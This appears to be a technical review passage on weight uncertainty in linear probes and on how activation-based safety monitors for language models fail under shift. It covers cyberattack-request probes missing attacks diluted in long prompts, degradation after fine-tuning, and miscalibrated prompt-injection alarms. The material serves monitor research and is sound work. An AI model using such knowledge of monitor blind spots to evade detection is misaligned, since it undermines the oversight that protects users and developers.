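*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new posterior for the last layer of image classifiers and tests it as a linear probe on frozen features. Each class $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$. The model treats the label as a separate yes/no answer for every class, and the probability of a yes is $\Phi(w_k^\top x)$, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function.

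This independent binary probit model allows an image to belong to several classes or to none. For predictions, the researchers therefore condition on the image belonging to exactly one class. The correct class then always has a higher probability than under the independent model, so the independent model's evidence lower bound is also a valid lower bound for the conditioned model.

To fit the weights, the method assumes that each image has a hidden score for each class, with mean $w_k^\top x$ and variance 1. The label gives only the sign of this score. For a positive label, the expected score is 0.80 if the current mean is 0 and 0.37 if it is −2. The large gap in the second case pulls the weights strongly towards a higher score for that image. The algorithm computes these expected scores, fits an ordinary Bayesian linear regression to them and repeats both steps. Each step has a closed form,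 so the decoder needs no gradient descent or learning rate.

The regression gives the posterior precision

$$\Lambda = \Lambda_0 + \sum_i x_ix_i^\top ,$$

where $\Lambda_0$ is the precision before the update. The labels do not appear in this formula, and all classes share one covariance matrix.

The fitted mean converges to the peak of the exact posterior for the independent model, as Laplace's does, but the covariance is smaller than Laplace's because every example adds its full $x_ix_i^\top$ to the precision matrix. Laplace adds $x_ix_i^\top$ scaled by the curvature of the probit loss, which is only 0.64 at a score of 0 and 0.11 at a score of 2. A probit decoder fitted to the ten labels has a first weight of 1.47, with a standard deviation of 0.55 under Laplace and 0.30 under this update.

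### Process noise

The method, which Marković and colleagues call a variational filter, processes the data in batches and uses the posterior after one batch as the prior for the next. Before each batch, it adds a constant $q$ to the variance of every weight. Adding this process noise assumes that the correct weights drift at random, as they would if the underlying network were still being trained.

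They keep the noise for frozen features too, because without it the covariance would shrink towards zero as training continued. Shrinking would be correct if every batch contained new, independent labels, but in their experiments the filter passes over the same images many times (39 times for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes). Without the noise, it would count each label again on every pass.

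Let $g$ be the precision that one batch contributes in some direction. For small $q$, the posterior variance in that direction settles near $\sqrt{q/g}$, which is the variance that the most recent $1/\sqrt{gq}$ batches would give on their own. For CIFAR-10, the researchers' search gave $q = 0.00577$ and batches of 64 images. If the activations have a mean square of 0.03 in every direction (the average per coordinate was between 0.01 and 0.06 on their five main tasks), the filter effectively uses only about the last ten batches. Its intervals are then roughly as wide as 600 labels would give, although the training set has 50,000.

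In a direction without training activations, the filter adds $q$ to the variance at every step and never removes it. Over the full 30,000 steps, the variance would rise from 1 to 174 with the settings for CIFAR-10 but only to 1.06 with those for Food-101, a set of food photographs. The search chose both values of $q$ by their likelihood on familiar images.

The noise lets the posterior allow for a changed relation between activations and labels. After $k$ steps without new labels, the drift model would add $kq\lVert x\rVert^2$ to the logit variance, even at familiar activations. However, the interval would widen as $k$ grew whether or not the relation had changed.

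### A temperature for each input

For a new input, the averaged probability of a yes for class $k$ is exactly

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_k^\top x}{s(x)}\right),\qquad s(x)=\sqrt{1+q\lVert x\rVert^2+x^\top\Sigma x},$$

where $m_k$ is the fitted mean of the class's weights. Marković and colleagues call $s(x)$ an input-dependent temperature. Temperature scaling is the special case in which $s$ is the same for every input. If the mean score is 2, the plug-in probability is 0.98. A score variance of 0.5 lowers it to 0.95, and a variance of 8 lowers it to 0.75.

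All classes share $s(x)$, so it never changes which class ranks highest. Because of the process noise, it can have a noticeable effect even on familiar images. Under the same assumption about the activations, a typical CIFAR-10 image has an $s$ of about 1.8. If the update counted each of the 50,000 labels once and added no noise, $s$ would be about 1.01, and the predictions would hardly differ from plug-in predictions.

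### Linear probes on DINOv3

The researchers tested the filter on four sizes of DINOv3, a family of image models trained without labels. They compared it with cross-entropy training followed by temperature scaling, and with VBLL with a separate variance for every weight. Each method had 30,000 training steps and its own hyperparameter search, and they repeated each final run with ten seeds.

The five main tasks have 37 to 196 classes and between 1,020 and about 75,800 training images. On the largest model, whose activations have 1,280 dimensions, the filter had the best accuracy and the best negative log-likelihood on every task. The gap was widest on Stanford Cars, where the filter's accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 88.4% for cross-entropy and 88.2% for VBLL. Their negative log-likelihoods were 0.257, 0.372 and 0.388, respectively.

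On the smallest model, the filter had a worse likelihood than temperature scaling on three of the five tasks. The researchers had tuned all three methods only for the largest model. On that model, VBLL did not beat temperature scaling in likelihood on any task, so a weight posterior was not enough to improve predictions on familiar images.

To test distribution shift, they trained probes on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and used the highest class probability to detect images from another dataset, such as SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The table gives the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate for the largest model.

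| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Cross-entropy with temperature scaling | VBLL | Variational filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

The differences are too large to come from random seeds. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.07 percentage points for the filter, 0.4 for VBLL and 0.6 for cross-entropy.

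### Variance or fitted weights

Marković and colleagues attribute the better detection to $s(x)$, which should be larger for unfamiliar images. They describe the highest class probability as a monotone function of the variance and call the results indirect evidence that the variance is informative. But the function is monotone only if the mean scores stay fixed, and they vary between images too.

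The filter's mean weights also differ from those of the other methods. On Stanford Cars they gave an accuracy advantage of more than four percentage points, and $s(x)$ cannot have contributed to it. On CIFAR-10 the advantage was only 0.1 points, but weights that classify familiar images equally well can still give very different scores to images of house numbers.

The methods also convert scores to probabilities differently. In the filter, the logarithm of a class's weight in the final probabilities is about $1.6(a+0.045a^3)$ for a score $a$, so doubling a score from 3 to 6 nearly quadruples this logarithm. This difference alone could change which images have a low maximum probability. VBLL also differs in using a diagonal covariance, which treats the weights as independent and so makes intervals too narrow for unusual combinations of features.

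On CIFAR-100, the filter detected house numbers best but had the worst likelihood on familiar images (0.203, compared with 0.188 for cross-entropy and 0.193 for VBLL), so better overall probabilities can't explain its advantage in detection. Its variance may have been too large for familiar images and even larger for unfamiliar ones, or the mean scores may have separated the two groups.

None of the reported experiments removes the variance while keeping the mean weights fixed. The closest one repeats the hyperparameter search with a different selection rule, which led to the smallest permitted noise, $q = 10^{-6}$. The false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 against SVHN tripled, which would put it near VBLL's. But $q$ also determines how much data the mean weights reflect. At the same batch size and activation scale, the filter's memory would grow from about 600 images to about 46,000, so the comparison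 changes both the mean and the variance. The new search could also have chosen a different batch size.

A simpler test, which needs no retraining, is to keep the trained mean weights, replace $s(x)$ with a single constant fitted on validation images, and measure detection again. If the false-positive rate stayed at 0.8%, the variance would have contributed nothing. If it rose to 2% or 3%, the variance would account for most of the improvement.

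In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the whole network on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested how well it detected drawings and other renditions of some of the same classes. With all three methods, detection peaked partway through training and then declined, while accuracy and likelihood on the renditions held steady or improved. AUROC fell from its peak by 0.073 for the filter, 0.059 for cross-entropy and 0.028 for VBLL. Cross-entropy training has no weight posterior, so a shrinking posterior can't explain the decline there. The researchers think a closer fit to the photographs makes the network more confident about the renditions too. Some feature collapse could also contribute, since the activations changed along with the last layer, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

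### The last layer and the rest of the network

Wilson and colleagues found little difference between last-layer and whole-network uncertainty, and they support this result with a theoretical argument about the model evidence. They approximate the network by a linear function of its weights around the trained values, using either all the weights or only those of the last layer. This gives two linear models with Gaussian priors, and they calculate the evidence for each as the number of labels and the layer widths grow in proportion.

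With a suitable prior precision and enough width relative to the number of labels, both versions reach the lowest possible negative log evidence, 1.42 nats per label. When there are far more labels than last-layer dimensions, only the whole-network version can reach it. This case is common; ImageNet, for example, gives ResNet-50 about 626 labels per last-layer dimension. However, the whole-network version's advantage disappeared in experiments with trained networks.

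A decoder with 400 labels for 4,096 dimensions is at the other extreme, where the theory predicts no difference. But the theory assumes untrained networks and labels unrelated to the inputs. It also evaluates how plausible the training labels are under the prior, and two models can give those labels the same plausibility but produce intervals of different widths for an unfamiliar input.

Wilson and colleagues draw samples much as sample-then-optimise does, adding random noise to the trained weights, then running gradient descent until the linear model again reproduces the network's outputs. If a last layer has more labels than dimensions, full convergence can remove all of the noise, so the method relies on stopping training before the directions with little variance have converged. The spread of the samples therefore depends on the initial noise and the length of training, as in a seed ensemble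 of linear decoders.

On nine standard regression datasets, the last-layer version had the better average likelihood on seven, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On image classification, both versions were among the best methods at separating correct predictions from errors and familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Deep ensembles did best overall, but they required too much computation to include in the ImageNet test.

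The language test used GPT-2, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers measured whether the variance of the predicted probabilities was higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. Using all the weights gave an AUROC of 0.842, and sampling and prediction took 2.55 hours. Using the last layer alone gave 0.823 and took 0.26 hours. The gap in AUROC is about one and a half standard errors over five runs, so using all the weights could have a small real advantage.

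The variance of the probabilities, like mutual information, depends strongly on the probability itself. For a binary classifier it is approximately $p^2(1-p)^2v$, where $v$ is the logit variance, so if $v$ is constant, a review at $p = 0.5$ has about 28 times the variance of one at $p = 0.95$. A method that gave every review the same logit interval width would therefore detect errors if its wrong predictions tended to be closer to 0.5 than its correct ones. The test also used no unfamiliar text, so it provides little evidence about whether the intervals widen under shift.

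### Sleep scoring across laboratories and species

Sørensen and colleagues tested shifts that arise in ordinary laboratory work. They trained networks on 169 day-long brain and muscle recordings from wild-type mice to classify four-second windows as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They then tested the networks on further recordings from wild-type mice and on five shifted groups, which included mice with narcolepsy, mice from other laboratories and rats.

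They used two networks, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU, and compared nine ways of approximating the weight posterior. All except last-layer Laplace cover the whole network. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights the network passes through late in training. SWAG also fits a Gaussian to those weights and averages predictions over that Gaussian. The table gives the negative log-likelihood per window, averaged over the five groups in the shifted columns.

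| Method | U-Sleep, familiar | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, familiar | CNN-GRU, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in prediction | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.161 | 0.423 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.185 | 0.460 | 0.157 | 0.396 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.161 | 0.423 |
| Mean-field variational Bayes | 0.213 | 0.415 | 0.172 | 0.390 |
| SWA | 0.141 | 0.435 | 0.135 | 0.396 |
| SWAG | 0.138 | 0.376 | 0.137 | 0.361 |
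| Deep ensemble of ten networks | 0.142 | 0.299 | 0.141 | 0.347 |

The Laplace approximation gave the same results as plug-in predictions to the reported precision. This is unsurprising on familiar recordings, because the training set has about 3.5 million labelled windows, so even a last layer with 10,000 weights would have 350 labels per weight.

Laplace should have had more effect under shift. U-Sleep's macro F1 score, which averages a measure of accuracy over the three sleep stages, fell from 89.7 to 76.0, but the logit variance evidently remained too small to matter. The shifted recordings may have produced activations within the well-determined directions, either because the features had collapsed or because the same activations now corresponded to different sleep stages. The prior, which the researchers had chosen for the macro F1 score on familiar recordings, could also have been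 too narrow to add much variance in unfamiliar directions.

The Laplace approximation also treats all windows as independent, but windows from one mouse on one day are correlated, as are tokens from one prompt. A day-long recording has 21,600 windows, so a correlation of only 0.01 between their errors would make the standard deviation of the average error about 15 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

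Comparing SWA with SWAG nearly provides the ablation missing from the filtering study. SWAG places a Gaussian around the same kind of weight average that SWA uses, so the two methods differ mainly in the variance. Adding the variance changed the likelihood score by at most 0.003 on familiar recordings, but under shift it improved the score from 0.435 to 0.376 for U-Sleep and from 0.396 to 0.361 for CNN-GRU. The confidence intervals across seeds overlap, and separate tuning may have made the averages differ somewhat. Still, this is the most direct evidence in these experiments that weight variance itself can help under shift, although the variance covers every layer of the network.

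Deep ensembles had the best likelihood under shift with both networks. Their AUROC for detecting shifted recordings was 0.81 with each network, while plug-in predictions reached 0.72 with U-Sleep and 0.75 with CNN-GRU. As in the CIFAR-100 experiment, a model could detect shift well without giving good probabilities. Two older sleep-scoring systems had higher AUROCs than the ensembles, 0.88 and 0.86, despite far worse likelihoods under shift (0.676 and 0.863).

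### From whole networks to decoders

The failure of last-layer Laplace in the sleep experiment could also occur in a decoder, because both use a Gaussian posterior over a linear readout. Such a posterior can give almost no warning of a substantial drop in accuracy. However, the sleep experiment had far more labels per weight than most decoders have. With fewer labels than dimensions, a shift along any direction absent from the training data would widen the interval unless the prior was very narrow. The sleep experiment used millions of labels, so it doesn't show how often real shifts have a large component in such directions.

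The gains from deep ensembles don't carry over to decoders that share the same frozen activations. In a deep ensemble, one network may preserve a difference between inputs that another discards. Training linear decoders on activations from separate networks would restore some of this diversity, but a monitor for a particular language model usually has to read that model's own activations.

Decoders also differ from classifiers in having no uncertainty about their features. A classifier retrained from scratch would learn different features, so a last-layer posterior omits part of the uncertainty in its predictions. A decoder reads one existing network, whose activation for each input is known exactly. The best linear fit to those activations is well defined, and estimating it does not involve uncertainty about the network's weights. Decoder intervals would therefore need no extra term for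 that uncertainty, even if whole-network methods had clearly outperformed last-layer ones.

A language model's activations may also respond differently to a shift. In the sleep networks and in most of Wilson and colleagues' tests, the features were trained for the same task as the last layer, which encourages a network to discard information irrelevant to that task. A language model learns its features by predicting text, and a truth or deception decoder is trained on them later. The model's activations probably retain more differences between inputs, including many irrelevant to the property being decoded. This reduces the risk of feature collapse but can also widen intervals for harmless changes of topic or style.

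## Observed failures of language model probes under shift

Studies have documented several ways that probes on language models fail when conditions change, but none of the studies measured the uncertainty in the probes' weights. Any claim that wider intervals would have warned of a failure is therefore an inference from the study's design.

### From short to long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes without long prompts and set the alarm thresholds on short ones. For the long test prompts, they placed attack requests before, after or inside large bodies of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

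| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging token scores dilutes an attack in a long prompt. Suppose each token of a 1,000-token attack scores 5 and each token of harmless code scores −3. The attack alone has a logit of 5, but surrounding it with 899,000 tokens of code lowers the logit to −2.99. The moving-average probe misses few long attacks, even though its weights are learned in the same way and only the method of combining token scores differs. The learned weights were therefore usable, although with the moving-average probe a long harmless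 prompt has many more chances to produce one high value.

Wider weight intervals would probably not have flagged this failure. For a linear decoder, the standard deviation of the logit at the average activation is never larger than the average standard deviation at the individual tokens. A harmful prompt that is almost entirely code has nearly the same average activation as harmless code. If the training data covered such code, the logit's interval is narrow and lies on the harmless side of zero. This resembles feature collapse, except that the difference between harmful and harmless inputs is lost in the probe's averaging rather than in the language model.

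An attention probe no longer failed on long prompts when it was trained on them, but this training took 22 times as much compute as training on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues prefer to change how the probe combines tokens.

They also trained 100 probes of each type with different random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The best seed on the test data was often much better than the one they kept. For the nonlinear probes, the 99 discarded copies form a seed ensemble, and their disagreement on long prompts would show how much training on short prompts left the weights undetermined.

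### Correctness probes on new datasets

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. They kept the test sets fixed and made the training data increasingly different from them, using 1,800 training examples each time. They scored the probes by the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how quickly the remaining answers improve as you discard the ones the probe rates least reliable. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.

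The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes are small neural networks that read the average activation over the answer's tokens. The answer probability comes from the language model itself and needs no training.

| Method | Same dataset | Mixed other datasets | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer probe, short answers | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
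| Last-layer probe, short answers | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Answer probability, short answers | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid, short answers | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Middle-layer probe, long answers | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Linear probes still did well when trained and tested on the same dataset, so the activations still contained the information about correctness. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the relation between activations and correctness changes between datasets. A weight posterior alone can't reveal such a change.

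However, the activations had shifted too. The hybrid method mixes the probe's score with the answer probability according to an example's Mahalanobis distance from the training data. It uses the answer probability alone for any example further away than half the training examples. On short answers, the hybrid performs the same as the answer probability in the last three columns, so nearly all the test examples must have been beyond that distance.

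A weight posterior would probably have widened in these cases. In ridge regression with a negligible penalty, the logit variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,x^\top C^{-1}x, \qquad C=\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top .$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance has the same form, except that it first subtracts the average training activation. Training on 1,800 labels leaves the prior variance unchanged in at least 2,296 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions.

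On one dataset of science questions, probe scores also varied more across random seeds under shift. The standard deviation across five seeds rose from 0.03 on familiar data to 0.10 after training on a different task for the middle-layer probe, and from 0.03 to 0.18 for the last-layer probe. Probes that differ this much in performance must also differ in some of their predictions, so the members of a seed ensemble would probably have disagreed more under shift. Stacey and colleagues did not test ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout.

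*From Signals to Transfer* compares linear probes on 19 kinds of features. For Qwen-3-8B, a probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.80 on a new dataset with the same type of question and 0.64 on other types. The AUROC of a probe on how each attention head divides its attention between prompt and answer fell from 0.82 to 0.55. A third probe used only three numbers, which summarise the variation between layers and the entropy of the output. Its AUROC only fell from 0.76 to 0.75, although its intervals would have been very narrow with about 800 labels for three weights.

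Some probes that take a single number as input did much worse. When trained on different datasets, they sometimes ranked the same test answers in roughly opposite orders. The study attributes this to training data that didn't reliably determine the sign of the weight. An interval for the weight could help test this explanation. With 800 balanced labels and a standardised feature, a small weight has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If two datasets give weights of 0.1 and −0.1, both intervals include zero and the sign is uncertain, whereas if they give 0.5 and −0.5, both intervals exclude zero and the relation between the feature and the label differs between the datasets.

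The study also trained probes on factual claims from biographies. Increasing the labels from 64 to 256 raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.78 on claims from the same source, but only from 0.58 to 0.62 on eight other sets of claims. The entropy of the model's output, which needs no labels, had an AUROC of 0.68 on those eight sets. The added labels would have narrowed a posterior over the probe's weights much more than the small gain on the other sets justified.

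### Updates to the underlying model

Developers often change a language model after they have trained a probe on it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested linear probes on two open-weight models before and after two types of update. One was quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, and the other was low-rank fine-tuning, which adds small trained matrices to the weights. The benchmark has 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and training sample.

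Probe AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases after quantization, depending on the method, but in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning. Drops this large occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information and 8% for probes that detect refusals. AUROC understated the loss of detection at a strict threshold. For probes that detect high-stakes requests, the median loss of AUROC was 0.014, but the share of these requests detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

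New probes trained on the updated activations recovered 98% of the lost AUROC in the median case, so the activations still contained the information, but the relation between activations and labels had changed. This kind of change doesn't necessarily widen the old probe's intervals. Suppose the old labels determined the weights equally well in every direction, and fine-tuning rotates all activations by 60 degrees. An activation that pointed along the weight vector and had a logit of 2 now has a logit of 1, but its interval is as wide as before because its length hasn't changed.

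Duan's probes had fewer than 600 training examples for activations with thousands of dimensions, so a full posterior might well have widened after some updates. Duan trained five probes for each combination of model, property and layer, each on a different 85% subsample of the labels, and one could measure how much the five disagree after an update. But these penalised probes, like a bootstrap ensemble, don't disagree along directions absent from all the training activations.

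An operator who knows that the model has changed doesn't need intervals as a warning. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient criterion that required recovering only half the lost AUROC. Typical recoveries were nearly complete. For personal information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

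### Alarm thresholds

A monitor needs a threshold, but AUROC doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds using negatives (examples without the property), aiming for 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would stay below a budget of 5% or 10%. The table shows test results for monitors that combine activations with text-based features.

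| Task | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Detected | False alarms, 10% budget | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Prompt injections | 0.799 | 0.0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |

Distribution shift isn't necessary to explain the low detection rates for high-stakes requests and refusals. For high-stakes requests, Gao had only 69 negatives, so the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit had to be the highest score among them. The actual false-alarm rate was far below the limit, and a lower threshold would have detected more. For refusals, with 372 negatives, the false-alarm rate was close to the 10% limit, and the probe still missed 22% of refusals. If the scores of positives and negatives followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.935 would correspond to about 79% detection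 at that false-alarm rate, so the observed 78% is unsurprising.

Weight uncertainty could improve detection at a fixed false-alarm rate only by changing how the probe ranks examples. Moderation might help if the highest-scoring negatives had larger logit variances than the positives, but Gao didn't measure this. Gao also tried changing the ranking through training, using a refusal probe trained to rank well specifically at false-alarm rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms. Gao treats this result as exploratory.

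The prompt-injection task involves a shift. An agent reads tool output that contains a malicious instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. Gao ran each case ten times and counted an alarm on any safe run as a false alarm for the whole case. Thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate gave actual rates of 18.7% for activations alone and 20.0% for the combined monitor. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would be 0.2%. A different probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual runs but detected none of the 38 positive cases at a 5% false-alarm budget.

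A monitor that used no activations also had a false-alarm rate of 20.0%, so the problem was not specific to the probe. The test cases involved different user tasks, and false alarms can be concentrated in a few kinds of task. At the 5% budget, both false alarms from the monitor without activations came from the 14 negative cases involving the messaging service Slack. A different mix of tasks can therefore change the false-alarm rate even if the monitor works equally well on each kind. Weight intervals might have widened for unfamiliar tasks, but not for familiar ones that had become more common. An operator could compare the logit variances of calibration and deployment inputs without labels, and a clear rise would be a reason to reset the threshold.

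In a fourth task, Gao wanted to predict when a web agent would fail but had only 23 independent negatives. To keep the false positive rate at or below 10%, the threshold must be at least the score that 10% of all negatives exceed. If all $m$ sampled negatives fall below that score, even the highest of them is too low a threshold. This happens with probability $0.9^m$, which must be at most 5%, so at least 29 negatives are needed. A 5% limit on the false positive rate would require 59. With 23 negatives the probability is 8.9%, so Gao set no threshold. A weight posterior can't replace the missing negatives, because the uncertainty is about the highest scores among negatives and would remain even if the weights were known exactly.

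### Labels from the deployment

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic conversations and tested them on six datasets that included medical transcripts and tool use. The average AUROC was 0.91. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised it to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, which was better than prompting Llama-3.3-70B to judge the conversations.

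A weight posterior could help choose which examples to label. If an input has logit variance $v$ and probability $p$, labelling it reduces the variance at that input to about

$$\frac{v}{1+p(1-p)\,v}.$$

For the ten-label decoder with prior precision 1, adding a label at (1, 3) would reduce the variance at that input from 9.4 to about 4.1, while adding one at (1, 0) would reduce the variance there only from 0.42 to 0.40. Choosing labels to reduce variance therefore favours inputs in directions that the old labels barely constrained.

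Choosing inputs to label by their variance under the old posterior would also tend to miss inputs whose relation to the property has changed along directions the training data covered well, because the posterior has little variance in those directions. Some of the labels should therefore go to a random sample of deployment inputs. A random sample is also needed to set a threshold, since inputs chosen for their high variance don't represent ordinary traffic. McKenzie and colleagues did not compare ways of choosing examples by weight uncertainty, so the size of any gain is unknown.

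The posterior could also serve as the prior for learning from the new labels, but it can easily be too confident. In a direction with unit variance, 8,000 old labels contribute a precision of up to 2,000, and 32 new labels contribute up to 8. At those values, the new labels would move the weight only 0.4% of the way to the value that fits them best. In a direction where the prior precision was 1 and the old labels contributed nothing, they would move it 89% of the way. If the relation may have changed, one can reduce the old precision before the update. Dividing 2,000 by 100 would let the new labels move the weight 29% of the way. The right divisor depends on how much the relation has changed, which can't be determined from the old labels.

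### Recalibration

McKenzie and colleagues' probes consistently underestimated the stakes. Adding a constant to every logit could correct much of this error, as well as the error that arises when a property becomes more or less common. Estimating a constant takes far fewer labels than estimating thousands of weights, but 32 labels still leave it uncertain. Its 95% interval is about ±0.7 if the labelled examples have probabilities near 0.5, and about ±1.2 if they are near 0.1.

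Recalibrating a probe by adding a constant to its logits, with or without multiplying them by a positive number, never changes the ranking of inputs, so it could not have restored the ranking accuracy lost in the experiments of Stacey and colleagues or Duan. It also applies the same correction to familiar and unfamiliar inputs, whereas a weight posterior could lower confidence for the unfamiliar ones alone. Lowering confidence still doesn't correct logits that are too high or too low on average, as with the underestimated stakes.

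### Referral to a stronger classifier

A probe that takes little compute can screen every input and refer the uncertain ones to a classifier that takes more. Kramár and colleagues refer inputs whose scores fall between two thresholds. Sending 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars. McKenzie and colleagues refer the inputs closest to the median score and average the two classifiers' predictions. This combination also beat either classifier alone.

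Both rules use only the score, so they don't refer an unfamiliar input with an extreme score. Suppose two inputs have a plug-in probability of 0.99, with logit variances of 0.4 and 25. Moderation lowers the first probability to 0.986 and the second to 0.80, so a rule that refers everything between 0.1 and 0.9 would refer only the second. Whether this helps depends on whether probes make their confident errors on inputs with high logit variance. The diluted attacks in long prompts probably had low variance, so using a posterior would not have caused them to be referred.

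Under a large shift, nearly every input may look unfamiliar. This happened with Stacey and colleagues' hybrid method, a form of referral that switches from the probe to a second classifier, the answer probability, when an input looks unfamiliar. The switch helped on short answers because the answer probability was still reliable. On long answers, the answer probability ranked no better than chance, and the hybrid scored 0.20 on familiar data, compared with 0.32 for the probe alone. If the second classifier is a language model that needs much more compute than the probe, referring every unfamiliar input also loses most of the compute saved by using the probe.

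The second classifier must also be accurate under the shift. On the long attacks where the averaging probe failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1%, but the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.4%.
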